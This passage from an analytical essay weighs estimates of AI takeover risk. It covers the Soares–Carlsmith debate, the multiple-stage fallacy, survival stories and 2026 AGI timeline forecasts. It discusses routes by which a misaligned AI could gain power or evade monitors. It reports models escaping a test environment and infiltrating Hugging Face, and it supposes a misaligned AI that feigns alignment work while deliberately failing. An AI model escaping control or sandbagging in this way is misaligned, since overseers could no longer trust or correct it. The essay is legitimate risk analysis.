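Soares also expects people to waste the warnings they do get. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. If governments couldn't stop a handful of academics, he asked, why would they stop an industry with enormous profits at stake? In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) report that the research was continuing largely unhindered, but that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

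Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a backlash despite doing far less damage than COVID-19. He asked Soares to imagine a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before the world stops it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Carlsmith thought this could lead to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill 50 million people but not capable enough to kill everyone.

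By 2025 he and Yudkowsky had another reason for doubt. They argue that a rogue superintelligence won't give a warning, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. People also can't learn from an accident unless they can find out what went wrong. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires near a leaky cooling line. When an AI company sees strange behaviour, it mostly retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a useful warning, but they think it would mainly help people who had prepared for it, much as the September 11 attacks gave an opening to American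 officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government.

According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an event would have to meet several conditions to change policy. It would have to come early enough, be sudden and vivid, surprise people, be blamed on AI by the public, and turn people against further AI development. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI had a part in it, and doctors would probably be using AI to fight it. People expect cyberattacks, and each new one may seem only a little worse than the last. Other candidates in the paper include employees of leading AI companies speaking out and an AI being caught trying to escape. The paper concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

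In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026). About 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said they agreed.

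This was much more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares had complained of a year earlier. The government's response was weaker, and Sanger and Volz (2026), in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, found almost no substantive action. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing to China. The Straits Times reported that the government had introduced a voluntary security review in August and that Congress had several bills before it, none close to becoming law. One would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The most drastic proposal would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, as Global News reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both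 a ban and a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

I count this mildly in Soares's favour, because binding limits didn't quickly follow a real escape, public alarm and calls for a slower pace from three of the industry's best-known executives. But the incident killed nobody and caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it doesn't test Carlsmith's prediction about what people would do after a catastrophe they could all see. It also turned a total ban from a fringe idea into a bill in Congress, which could speed up the response to a worse incident.

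### The routes that stay open

A misaligned system might gain power by hacking, persuading people, inventing new technology, controlling a large part of the economy, or using authority that people have given it. Each of these broad classes contains many possible routes. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of closing each of the five, independently. The chance that they close all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one stays open. An ordinary accident might never involve the remaining gap, but a capable system would look for it, and if it is better than the defenders at science or security, it may find one they haven't listed. Some routes are also hard to close because closing them makes the AI less useful, as when a company never lets it spend money or give instructions.

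Carlsmith doubted that all the routes were equally plausible. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that without some powerful new technology, it is harder to tell a story in which AI takes over through persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons, especially if it can't hack into whatever it likes. But he allowed that the most dangerous routes might be ones nobody has thought of. He also didn't think his report had left out many routes, because almost any story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and people losing power, however the AI causes it, and so most routes fit his premises.

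Defenders can also guard against many routes at once. Training a system not to want power, monitoring it and limiting its access to computers can all work against routes that nobody has listed. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that by the time the first superintelligence appeared, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent a lot of effort improving security and testing the systems that monitor it, and rival companies would have powerful AIs of their own. This makes an easy takeover by a single system less likely, but it means relying on other AIs that might also go rogue, separately or together. By default he expects the world to reach a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in power only if they restrict what AIs can do or if the AIs choose not to take over. He thereby accepts a good part of Soares's picture, though the condition doesn't by itself make takeover likely.

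### Everything that has to go right

By 2022, Soares put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within the lifetimes of people then alive at over 90%. He thinks most of the ways things could turn out end in ruin and that humanity has to walk a tightrope to survive, although people kept telling him that his forecast must depend on an unlikely chain of events. In his view, survival requires a workable plan for using AGI to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world, and at least one leading organization has to know the plan and have time to carry it out. Alignment researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, doing much of the work without an AGI to study. The organization's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and everyone there has to keep the technology secret.

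Soares doesn't multiply the probabilities of these requirements together, because a very good technical solution could make up for bad management, and a society competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Listing more requirements therefore can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Most of his remaining hope is that he is wrong about that, or that his whole model is mistaken. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had left out the crucial premise that an early rogue AI would win. Bensinger answered that human brains never evolved to do science and are bad at it, so machines should overtake them easily. He cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human play after about three days of practice against itself, but granted that this doesn't prove the same will happen in sciences that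 depend on data from the physical world.

The fact that most possible outcomes are bad doesn't show that a bad one is likely. Most ways of putting metal together don't make a working rocket, but NASA's launches usually succeed. Bensinger himself uses this example, and says that having many routes to disaster isn't a conclusive argument that disaster is likely. It only shows how someone could reasonably assign a high probability to disaster, given enough evidence that people aren't steering well.

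Bensinger also reproduces an exchange about whether uncertainty should make people more hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared a good outcome to a winning lottery ticket, where not knowing which numbers will come up doesn't raise the odds to 50-50. Aryeh Englander replied that his uncertainty was about whose model was right. Other thoughtful people had models on which AI was much less dangerous, he said, and Yudkowsky should lower his estimate of the danger unless he was very sure they were wrong. Yudkowsky answered that every very hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty, so someone who always gave them weight could never notice a hopeless situation. That is a good reason not to judge a view by how many people hold it, but I don't think it answers Englander, who wanted to weight each model by how good it was.

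In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a version of the argument in which AGI arrives by 2070, people at MIRI think it will very probably end in catastrophe, and the reader has to decide how likely they are to be right. Someone who gives them a 30% chance of being right, and puts the risk at 95% if they are and 5% if they aren't, gets a 32% risk of catastrophe, conditional on AGI by 2070. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that MIRI is right.

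## How the number of steps and routes changes the estimate

In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also objected to the form of the estimate. He thought that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give a low number, and a lower one the more steps there are.

The multiplication itself isn't what goes wrong. For three steps, the product rule gives

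P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The last two factors multiply to the probability of "B and C" given A, so a forecaster can merge B and C into a single step without changing the total. Suppose A has a 60% chance, B has a 50% chance given A, and C has an 80% chance given both. The total is 24%. Merging B and C gives a step with a 40% chance, and 60% × 40% is again 24%. Splitting a step also leaves the total unchanged. If someone divides C into ten smaller steps, their probabilities must still multiply to 80%, so they have to average almost 98% each. If a forecaster's total depends on how many steps she divides the same scenario into, at least one of her probabilities is wrong.

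Unlike splitting an existing step, adding one that takeover doesn't strictly need should lower the product of the step probabilities, because the product is then the probability of a narrower scenario. A forecaster would be wrong to keep calling it the probability of takeover.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares objects that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about one half. With *n* steps, the overall probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report were mostly an exercise in this "multi-stage fallacy".

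Carlsmith's numbers fit the pattern poorly. A forecaster who gave every step a probability near one half would get a total about eight times as high with three steps as with six. Carlsmith's total hardly changed, because his average probability per step (the geometric mean) fell from about 61% to about 36%. But this is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he wrote the three-step version after he was used to thinking in six steps, and he deliberately made the two consistent. If the six-step estimate was too low, the three-step one would be too low as well. Carlsmith himself doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

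The standard example of the fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had got through four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Silver may have been right to start with a low number, but he was wrong to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still face no better than even odds at the fifth and sixth. Trump didn't need to get through the sixth, a fight at the party convention, because he won enough delegates beforehand.

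Once the earlier steps have happened, later steps should often get much higher probabilities than they had at the outset. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the pessimists are right about AI. If they are, each of the three steps to takeover has a 90% chance of happening, and if the optimists are right instead, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, she should give every step 50%. But the first step would be evidence that the pessimists are right, and if it happened, her confidence in them should rise to 90%. The second step would then have an 82% chance, and the third, if the second happened too, an 89% chance. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 36.5%, whereas leaving them all at 50% would give 12.5%. If takeover needed six such steps, the correct total would be 27%, and leaving every step at 50% would give 1.6%.

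Soares made the same point without the numbers. He argued that if two surprising steps have already happened, some underlying force probably makes the remaining ones likely. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that this force could be very fast AI progress, general incompetence in the world's institutions, or Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". He was less sure that all the steps were linked in reality, because how easy alignment is doesn't obviously depend on when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought those questions were linked mainly because evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one is a reason to trust him on the others.

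People find this kind of adjustment hard to make in the imagination. They change their minds much more when Trump actually wins four stages than when someone asks them to suppose that he has. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. The blogger jefftk disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had cited jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example of the fallacy. jefftk answered that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and had been hoping for a high number. He admitted that his first version had mistakenly listed so many catch-all categories for unforeseen problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

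jefftk also suggested a way to catch such mistakes. Someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China has contradicted himself, unless he thinks that any war would be against both. Comparing a step with its parts in this way is a good habit. His evidence that the method works is less relevant to AI. Businesses estimate how many people will end up buying something by multiplying the proportions who get through each stage of the sale, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many customers got through each stage last month, and nobody has such counts for AI takeover.

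Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave its six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Part of the gap may come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Slightly higher probabilities for the premises could explain the rest. His average is about 87%, and an average of 93% would bring the product up to 65%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in something is 87% or 93%, yet over six premises the difference changes the result by 21 percentage points.

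Soares tried the same comparison on himself. His three-step estimate was 77%, and he guessed that a six-step estimate would be lower. He then wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Rounding may account for much of this gap. In the three-step version, he put the probability of catastrophe at 95% once the first two steps had happened. To get the same figure from the last three of the six steps, he would have needed about 97.5% for two of them and 100% for the third, but he was choosing numbers to the nearest 5%.

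### Many routes inside one step

A short model can leave out how takeover happens, because its last step, that misaligned systems disempower humanity, is true if any route to power works. A forecaster who believes there are too many routes to block in advance can express this as a single high probability, as Soares did with his 95%, without thinking any particular route is likely.

Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance of takeover is 65%, as with the ten developers, and closing one route completely lowers it only to 61%. If instead all ten work when the AI is far more capable than the people defending against it, and none work otherwise, the total chance is 10%. In a less extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the AI outclasses its defenders. If it does, each route has an independent 50% chance of working, and if it doesn't,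 none work. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of takeover is 20%.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one works | After closing one route |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can ever work | 100% | 90% |
| Independent | 65% | 61% |
| Only open if the AI outclasses its defenders | 20% | 20% |
| All work or all fail | 10% | 10% |

Every row has the same number of routes, so a long list of dangers doesn't by itself show how large the total risk is. How the routes are related also affects which measures would help. When the routes share a cause, such as the AI outclassing its defenders, closing one route barely lowers the total, but halving the chance of that cause would halve it.

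The routes also share the earlier steps of the model. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives and, if it does, a 50% chance that it is misaligned. If a misaligned AGI has ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The overall probability of takeover is then 80% × 50% × 65%, or 26%. Each complete path, from the arrival of AGI to takeover by one route, has a 4% chance. Combining the ten paths as if they were independent gives 34%, which is too high, because when one path fails, AGI usually has not arrived or is aligned, and the other nine fail too.

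*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error to the one that worried Soares. If someone slightly overestimates the chance of each route and lists enough of them, the estimated chance that at least one happens becomes very large. With ten independent routes, raising the estimate for each from 5% to 10% raises the combined chance from 40% to 65%. People seldom do this calculation. They say that their case is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large number, which makes the overestimate harder to spot.

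### Survival as the long list

Carlsmith tried to guard against biased framing by restating his steps as ways for things to go well. Soares replied that this doesn't solve the problem. If any one of six things is enough for survival, and each is given a probability of one half, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. With three things, it is 7 in 8. So Soares was not reassured when a conjunctive 5% chance of catastrophe became a disjunctive 95% chance of survival.

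He wanted forecasters to try a conjunctive account of survival as well. In his example, humanity needs three things to reach 2070 alive:

1. at least twenty years to prepare;
2. a technical problem of alignment that turns out to be pretty easy;
3. a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own estimates. He was showing that the same cautious habits that produce a low risk of catastrophe can also produce a low chance of survival.

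A forecaster can't accept both results, because a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival leave 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for. That remainder includes some futures in which people survive even though one of the three requirements is missing, and others in which catastrophe happens even though one of Carlsmith's premises is false. The forecaster has to estimate how likely each kind is before she can trust either number.

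Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three things. People might survive even if AGI arrived within twenty years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. These exceptions can matter a lot. If there is a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the total rises from 22.5% to about 46%. (This still assumes that people are certain to survive when they have all three.)

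He also thought there is a fact about how conjunctive an argument is, meaning how far it depends on several things all being true, and that a good formulation should show this. For example, someone might predict that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely things, and treating it as one event would hide this. He had already warned in the report that compressing an argument into very few premises can conceal how much it requires. He told Soares that an AI takeover requires at least that someone builds the AI and that people lose control as a result. He regarded three premises as close to the minimum, since people can reasonably be uncertain about timelines, alignment and the final failure for different reasons.

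When one factor makes several steps likely, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. If Trump could win every stage because he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely it is that he is one, and then allow for the chance that he wins even if he isn't. For AI, a forecaster could estimate the risk separately for different speeds of progress or levels of government competence. This seems better than choosing between three steps and six, because it shows the correlation between steps. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive, but he thought that in this case survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, and that Carlsmith's format had hidden this. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about AI and the people building it.

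### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then identifies four main ways humanity might survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve their goals. In the oversight story, it would serve some systems' goals, but people can reliably detect those systems and switch them off.

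Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" for extinction, for a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and for a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't use it for a world that AI systems govern while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, though this would be a takeover if humanity hadn't chosen it and couldn't reverse it. They also count terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which would not be an AI takeover. Their estimates are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Soares's.

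They find problems with every story. A technical plateau that rules out only superintelligence may not be enough, because millions of AIs with human-level abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. A ban would require countries to agree on the danger and resist racing ahead. It would also have to last, and no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

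Alignment in this sense requires less than moral perfection. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics, or one that flew off to explore space, might leave people alone. But if a company's AIs all left for space, the company would build more useful ones. Oversight has a similar weakness, since developers who have made one generation of systems safe will be tempted to build a more powerful one. Small risks also accumulate. If oversight has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, the risk is 5% over fifty years, 63% over a thousand and 95% over three thousand.

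To get an overall estimate, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

They work through several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

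| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the risk of destruction. The paper argues that each story faces difficulties that make the strong optimist's position unreasonable, so the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who thinks a plateau is 80% likely would need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would save us without one to keep the total risk down to 5%.

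Soares's worry also applies to the moderate optimist's 6.25%. That figure is the product of four probabilities of one half, so adding a fifth story with the same probability would halve it. The paper presents survival stories as a way to make optimists explain themselves, but multiplying the probabilities still favours the optimists, because destruction requires every story to fail.

It therefore matters whether the layers tend to fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each story has an 80% chance of success, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each story still has a 50% chance overall, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the chance that all four fail is 21%, more than three times her estimate. Cappelen and colleagues say that survival depends on whether the holes in the layers are independent, and point out that conflict between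 people and AIs would make both alignment and oversight harder.

One layer can also weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper proposes that some safety work go into turning the accidents and near misses that do occur into support for a ban. It doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

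The arrival date doesn't appear in this model because its horizon is a few thousand years. A technical plateau saves humanity only if it lasts, so the estimate is the same whether the first dangerous system appears in 2040 or 2400. The paper mentions that developers might run out of human-written training data, but it treats this as more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. In Carlsmith's three-step model, 35 of the 95 percentage points of survival came from worlds where nobody could build APS systems affordably by 2070. Over thousands of years, most of those worlds would probably face the danger and would need a ban, alignment or oversight to survive.

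Cappelen and colleagues note that if every survival story is going to fail, a later failure is better than an earlier one. A forecast to 2070 that used their method would need another survival story, in which dangerous AI hasn't arrived by then.

### Critics of the survival stories

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc thinks the paper gives too little reason to doubt the alignment story. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Like Thorstad, he separates finding power useful from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He argues that to threaten the alignment story, the paper would have to show that AIs with a wide range of goals would do best by seeking power even if that meant destroying humanity. If his objection led the moderate optimist to raise her estimate for alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall from 6.25%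 to 1.25%.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they meant to show only that people shouldn't be nearly certain alignment will succeed, not that it will fail. They add that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, while people might have no way to deter a much more powerful AI. That is a fair answer to the comparison with countries, but it still leaves a wide gap between the optimists' estimates and the pessimists'.

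The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. There could be many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no individual human has ever been able to destroy humanity, and large groups find it hard to coordinate to do so. Humanity survives in this story even though nobody has banned AI, aligned every system or kept the misaligned ones under human oversight. Adding a fifth category for "any other way of surviving" wouldn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can't sensibly estimate the probability of stories she hasn't thought of.

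Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, since they may omit ways to survive. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, since they may omit ways for things to go wrong. He recommends using both, and if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is useful, but it corrects only for omissions, so a forecaster who assigns too much probability to the four listed stories can still set the upper bound too low.

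Cappelen and colleagues accept a world of many AIs as a fifth story, though they aren't sure it would be safer than a world with one. Suppose AIs have a 50% chance of being aligned. With a single superintelligence, people have an even chance of losing everything. With many, the aligned half might bargain for about half of the world's resources on people's behalf. But the AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and alignment might have made the aligned ones weaker. If the moderate optimist gave this fifth story a 20% chance after the other four had failed, her estimate would drop from 6.25% to 5%.

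On the other side, another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, pointed out that people might survive alongside AIs for a very long time with an unacceptably low standard of living. The authors concede that their definition of existential risk omits this outcome.

They also accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or trouble with the babysitter, and it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The comparison makes their list look more reliable than it is. People know why their friends miss parties from seeing it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

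## The case that the arrival date decides

The risk of AI takeover by the cut-off date can't exceed the chance that AGI arrives by then. Every condition in a conjunctive model limits the risk in this way, but the arrival date also affects the other conditions. If AGI comes later, researchers have longer to work on alignment and governments have longer to prepare, so the risk after arrival may be lower too. The best argument for timing relies mostly on this effect.

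### Time needed and time available

Suppose people need N more years of work before they can build AGI that doesn't seek power, and have A years before someone deploys a system that could take over. They finish too late if N is greater than A. Nobody knows either number, so a forecaster has to estimate P(N > A), the probability that the time needed is greater than the time available:

P(N > A) = sum, over each number of years *a*, of P(A = *a*) × P(N > *a*, given A = *a*)

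This is the earlier sum over arrival years, with the conditional risk replaced by the chance that alignment takes too long. The two aren't quite the same, because people might stop a misaligned system, and an AGI built too early might still be harmless.

The table gives the chance of finishing too late for three imaginary forecasters.

| View of the time needed | 2 years available | 10 years available | 30 years available |
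|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (30% chance), 5 years (40%) or 20 years (30%) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Certainly 1 year | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certainly 100 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first forecaster has much reason to care about the date. Her chance of finishing too late falls from 70% to zero as the time available grows, although her view of alignment stays the same. Bensinger thought the bare minimum of alignment work could easily take more than 50 years, which puts him close to the bottom row unless AGI is generations away. The case for timing is strongest for someone who thinks alignment might take anywhere from a year to a few decades, which is roughly the range of published forecasts for AGI's arrival.

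However, years are a poor measure of the time available for alignment research if AI does much of that work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asks the reader to imagine the least intelligent AI that could solve alignment. It might be no cleverer than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for what would feel to them like centuries. It can solve the problem in time if it comes before any AI that could bring about the "point of no return", after which humans couldn't plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. On this view, the outcome depends on which of the two comes first. Faster progress brings both forward, so the outcome could be the same whether they arrive around 2028 or around 2045.

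Alexander gives reasons why the helpful AI might come second. Alignment is partly philosophical, and companies mostly train AI on work with clear right answers. A misaligned AI might also pretend to work on the problem while deliberately failing. He still thinks time matters, and puts the chance of doom 20 percentage points lower with a good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre one that its company rushes.

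Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, is another reason to doubt that safety checks will keep pace with AI development. Once it begins, each new model arrives sooner than the last. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, developers then have less time to check that each model is safe before it helps build the next one. Checking can keep up only if AI speeds it up as much as it speeds up building.

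### Preparing governments and companies

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, governments and most industries have barely adopted AI. The US government hasn't invested much in safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. In the 2035 world, people would have lived for a decade with AI at least as good as today's. Banks and power companies could have used it to strengthen their defences, and officials would know more about what they were regulating.

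People working on safety would probably have more money and colleagues, too. Many of them come from the effective altruism community, which Forethought estimates has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large.

Later arrival may also mean slower progress afterwards. Better software can improve AI faster than better chips or new chip factories can, and AI will probably learn to do the software work first. An early burst of self-improvement would therefore tend to be fast. If arrival is late because each improvement is difficult and expensive, later improvements will probably be slow as well. That would help developers who plan to use trusted, weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones, since this works badly if the stronger ones are suddenly much better.

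Later AI might be much harder to align than current AI. Developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems understand human values before anyone tries to instil them. A later kind of AI might instead learn mainly by trial and error, as game-playing programs do. N would then be larger in worlds where A is larger, and waiting would help less than the table suggests. Forethought calls this the most convincing counterargument, but still concludes that takeover is less likely if AGI comes later.

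### Arrival forecasts in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

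The growth rate of AI time horizons seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

It is less clear how well these tasks represent real work. Most have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests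 a horizon of roughly three hours on everyday research, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. A constant gap of that size would delay AGI by only about a year. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, people who extrapolate METR's trend will expect AGI too early.

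Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon, though they define it differently. Shane Legg predicts "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also called it premature to say, as Huang and Brockman had, that AGI had already arrived.

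Demis Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI. He said in a January 2026 interview, quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), that a system would have to be able to come up with something like general relativity, which he thought was five to ten years away. By October he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Marcus, a critic of the industry's forecasts, shares Hassabis's January definition and doesn't expect anything to meet it this decade.

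In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives a wider range of dates. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for the later dates partly because AI might run into some obstacle, and partly because a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects.

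### What moved the *AI 2027* authors

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over the work of improving AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have repeatedly revised their forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with that system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

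By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In Kokotajlo's model less than three months before, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was under 4%.

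Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The report also covers only one company. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

*AI 2027* links arrival to danger much as the comparison of N and A does. It argues that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. If such a system is coming in 2027, it concludes, the industry urgently needs to pause or slow down. Co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast for the system's arrival had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

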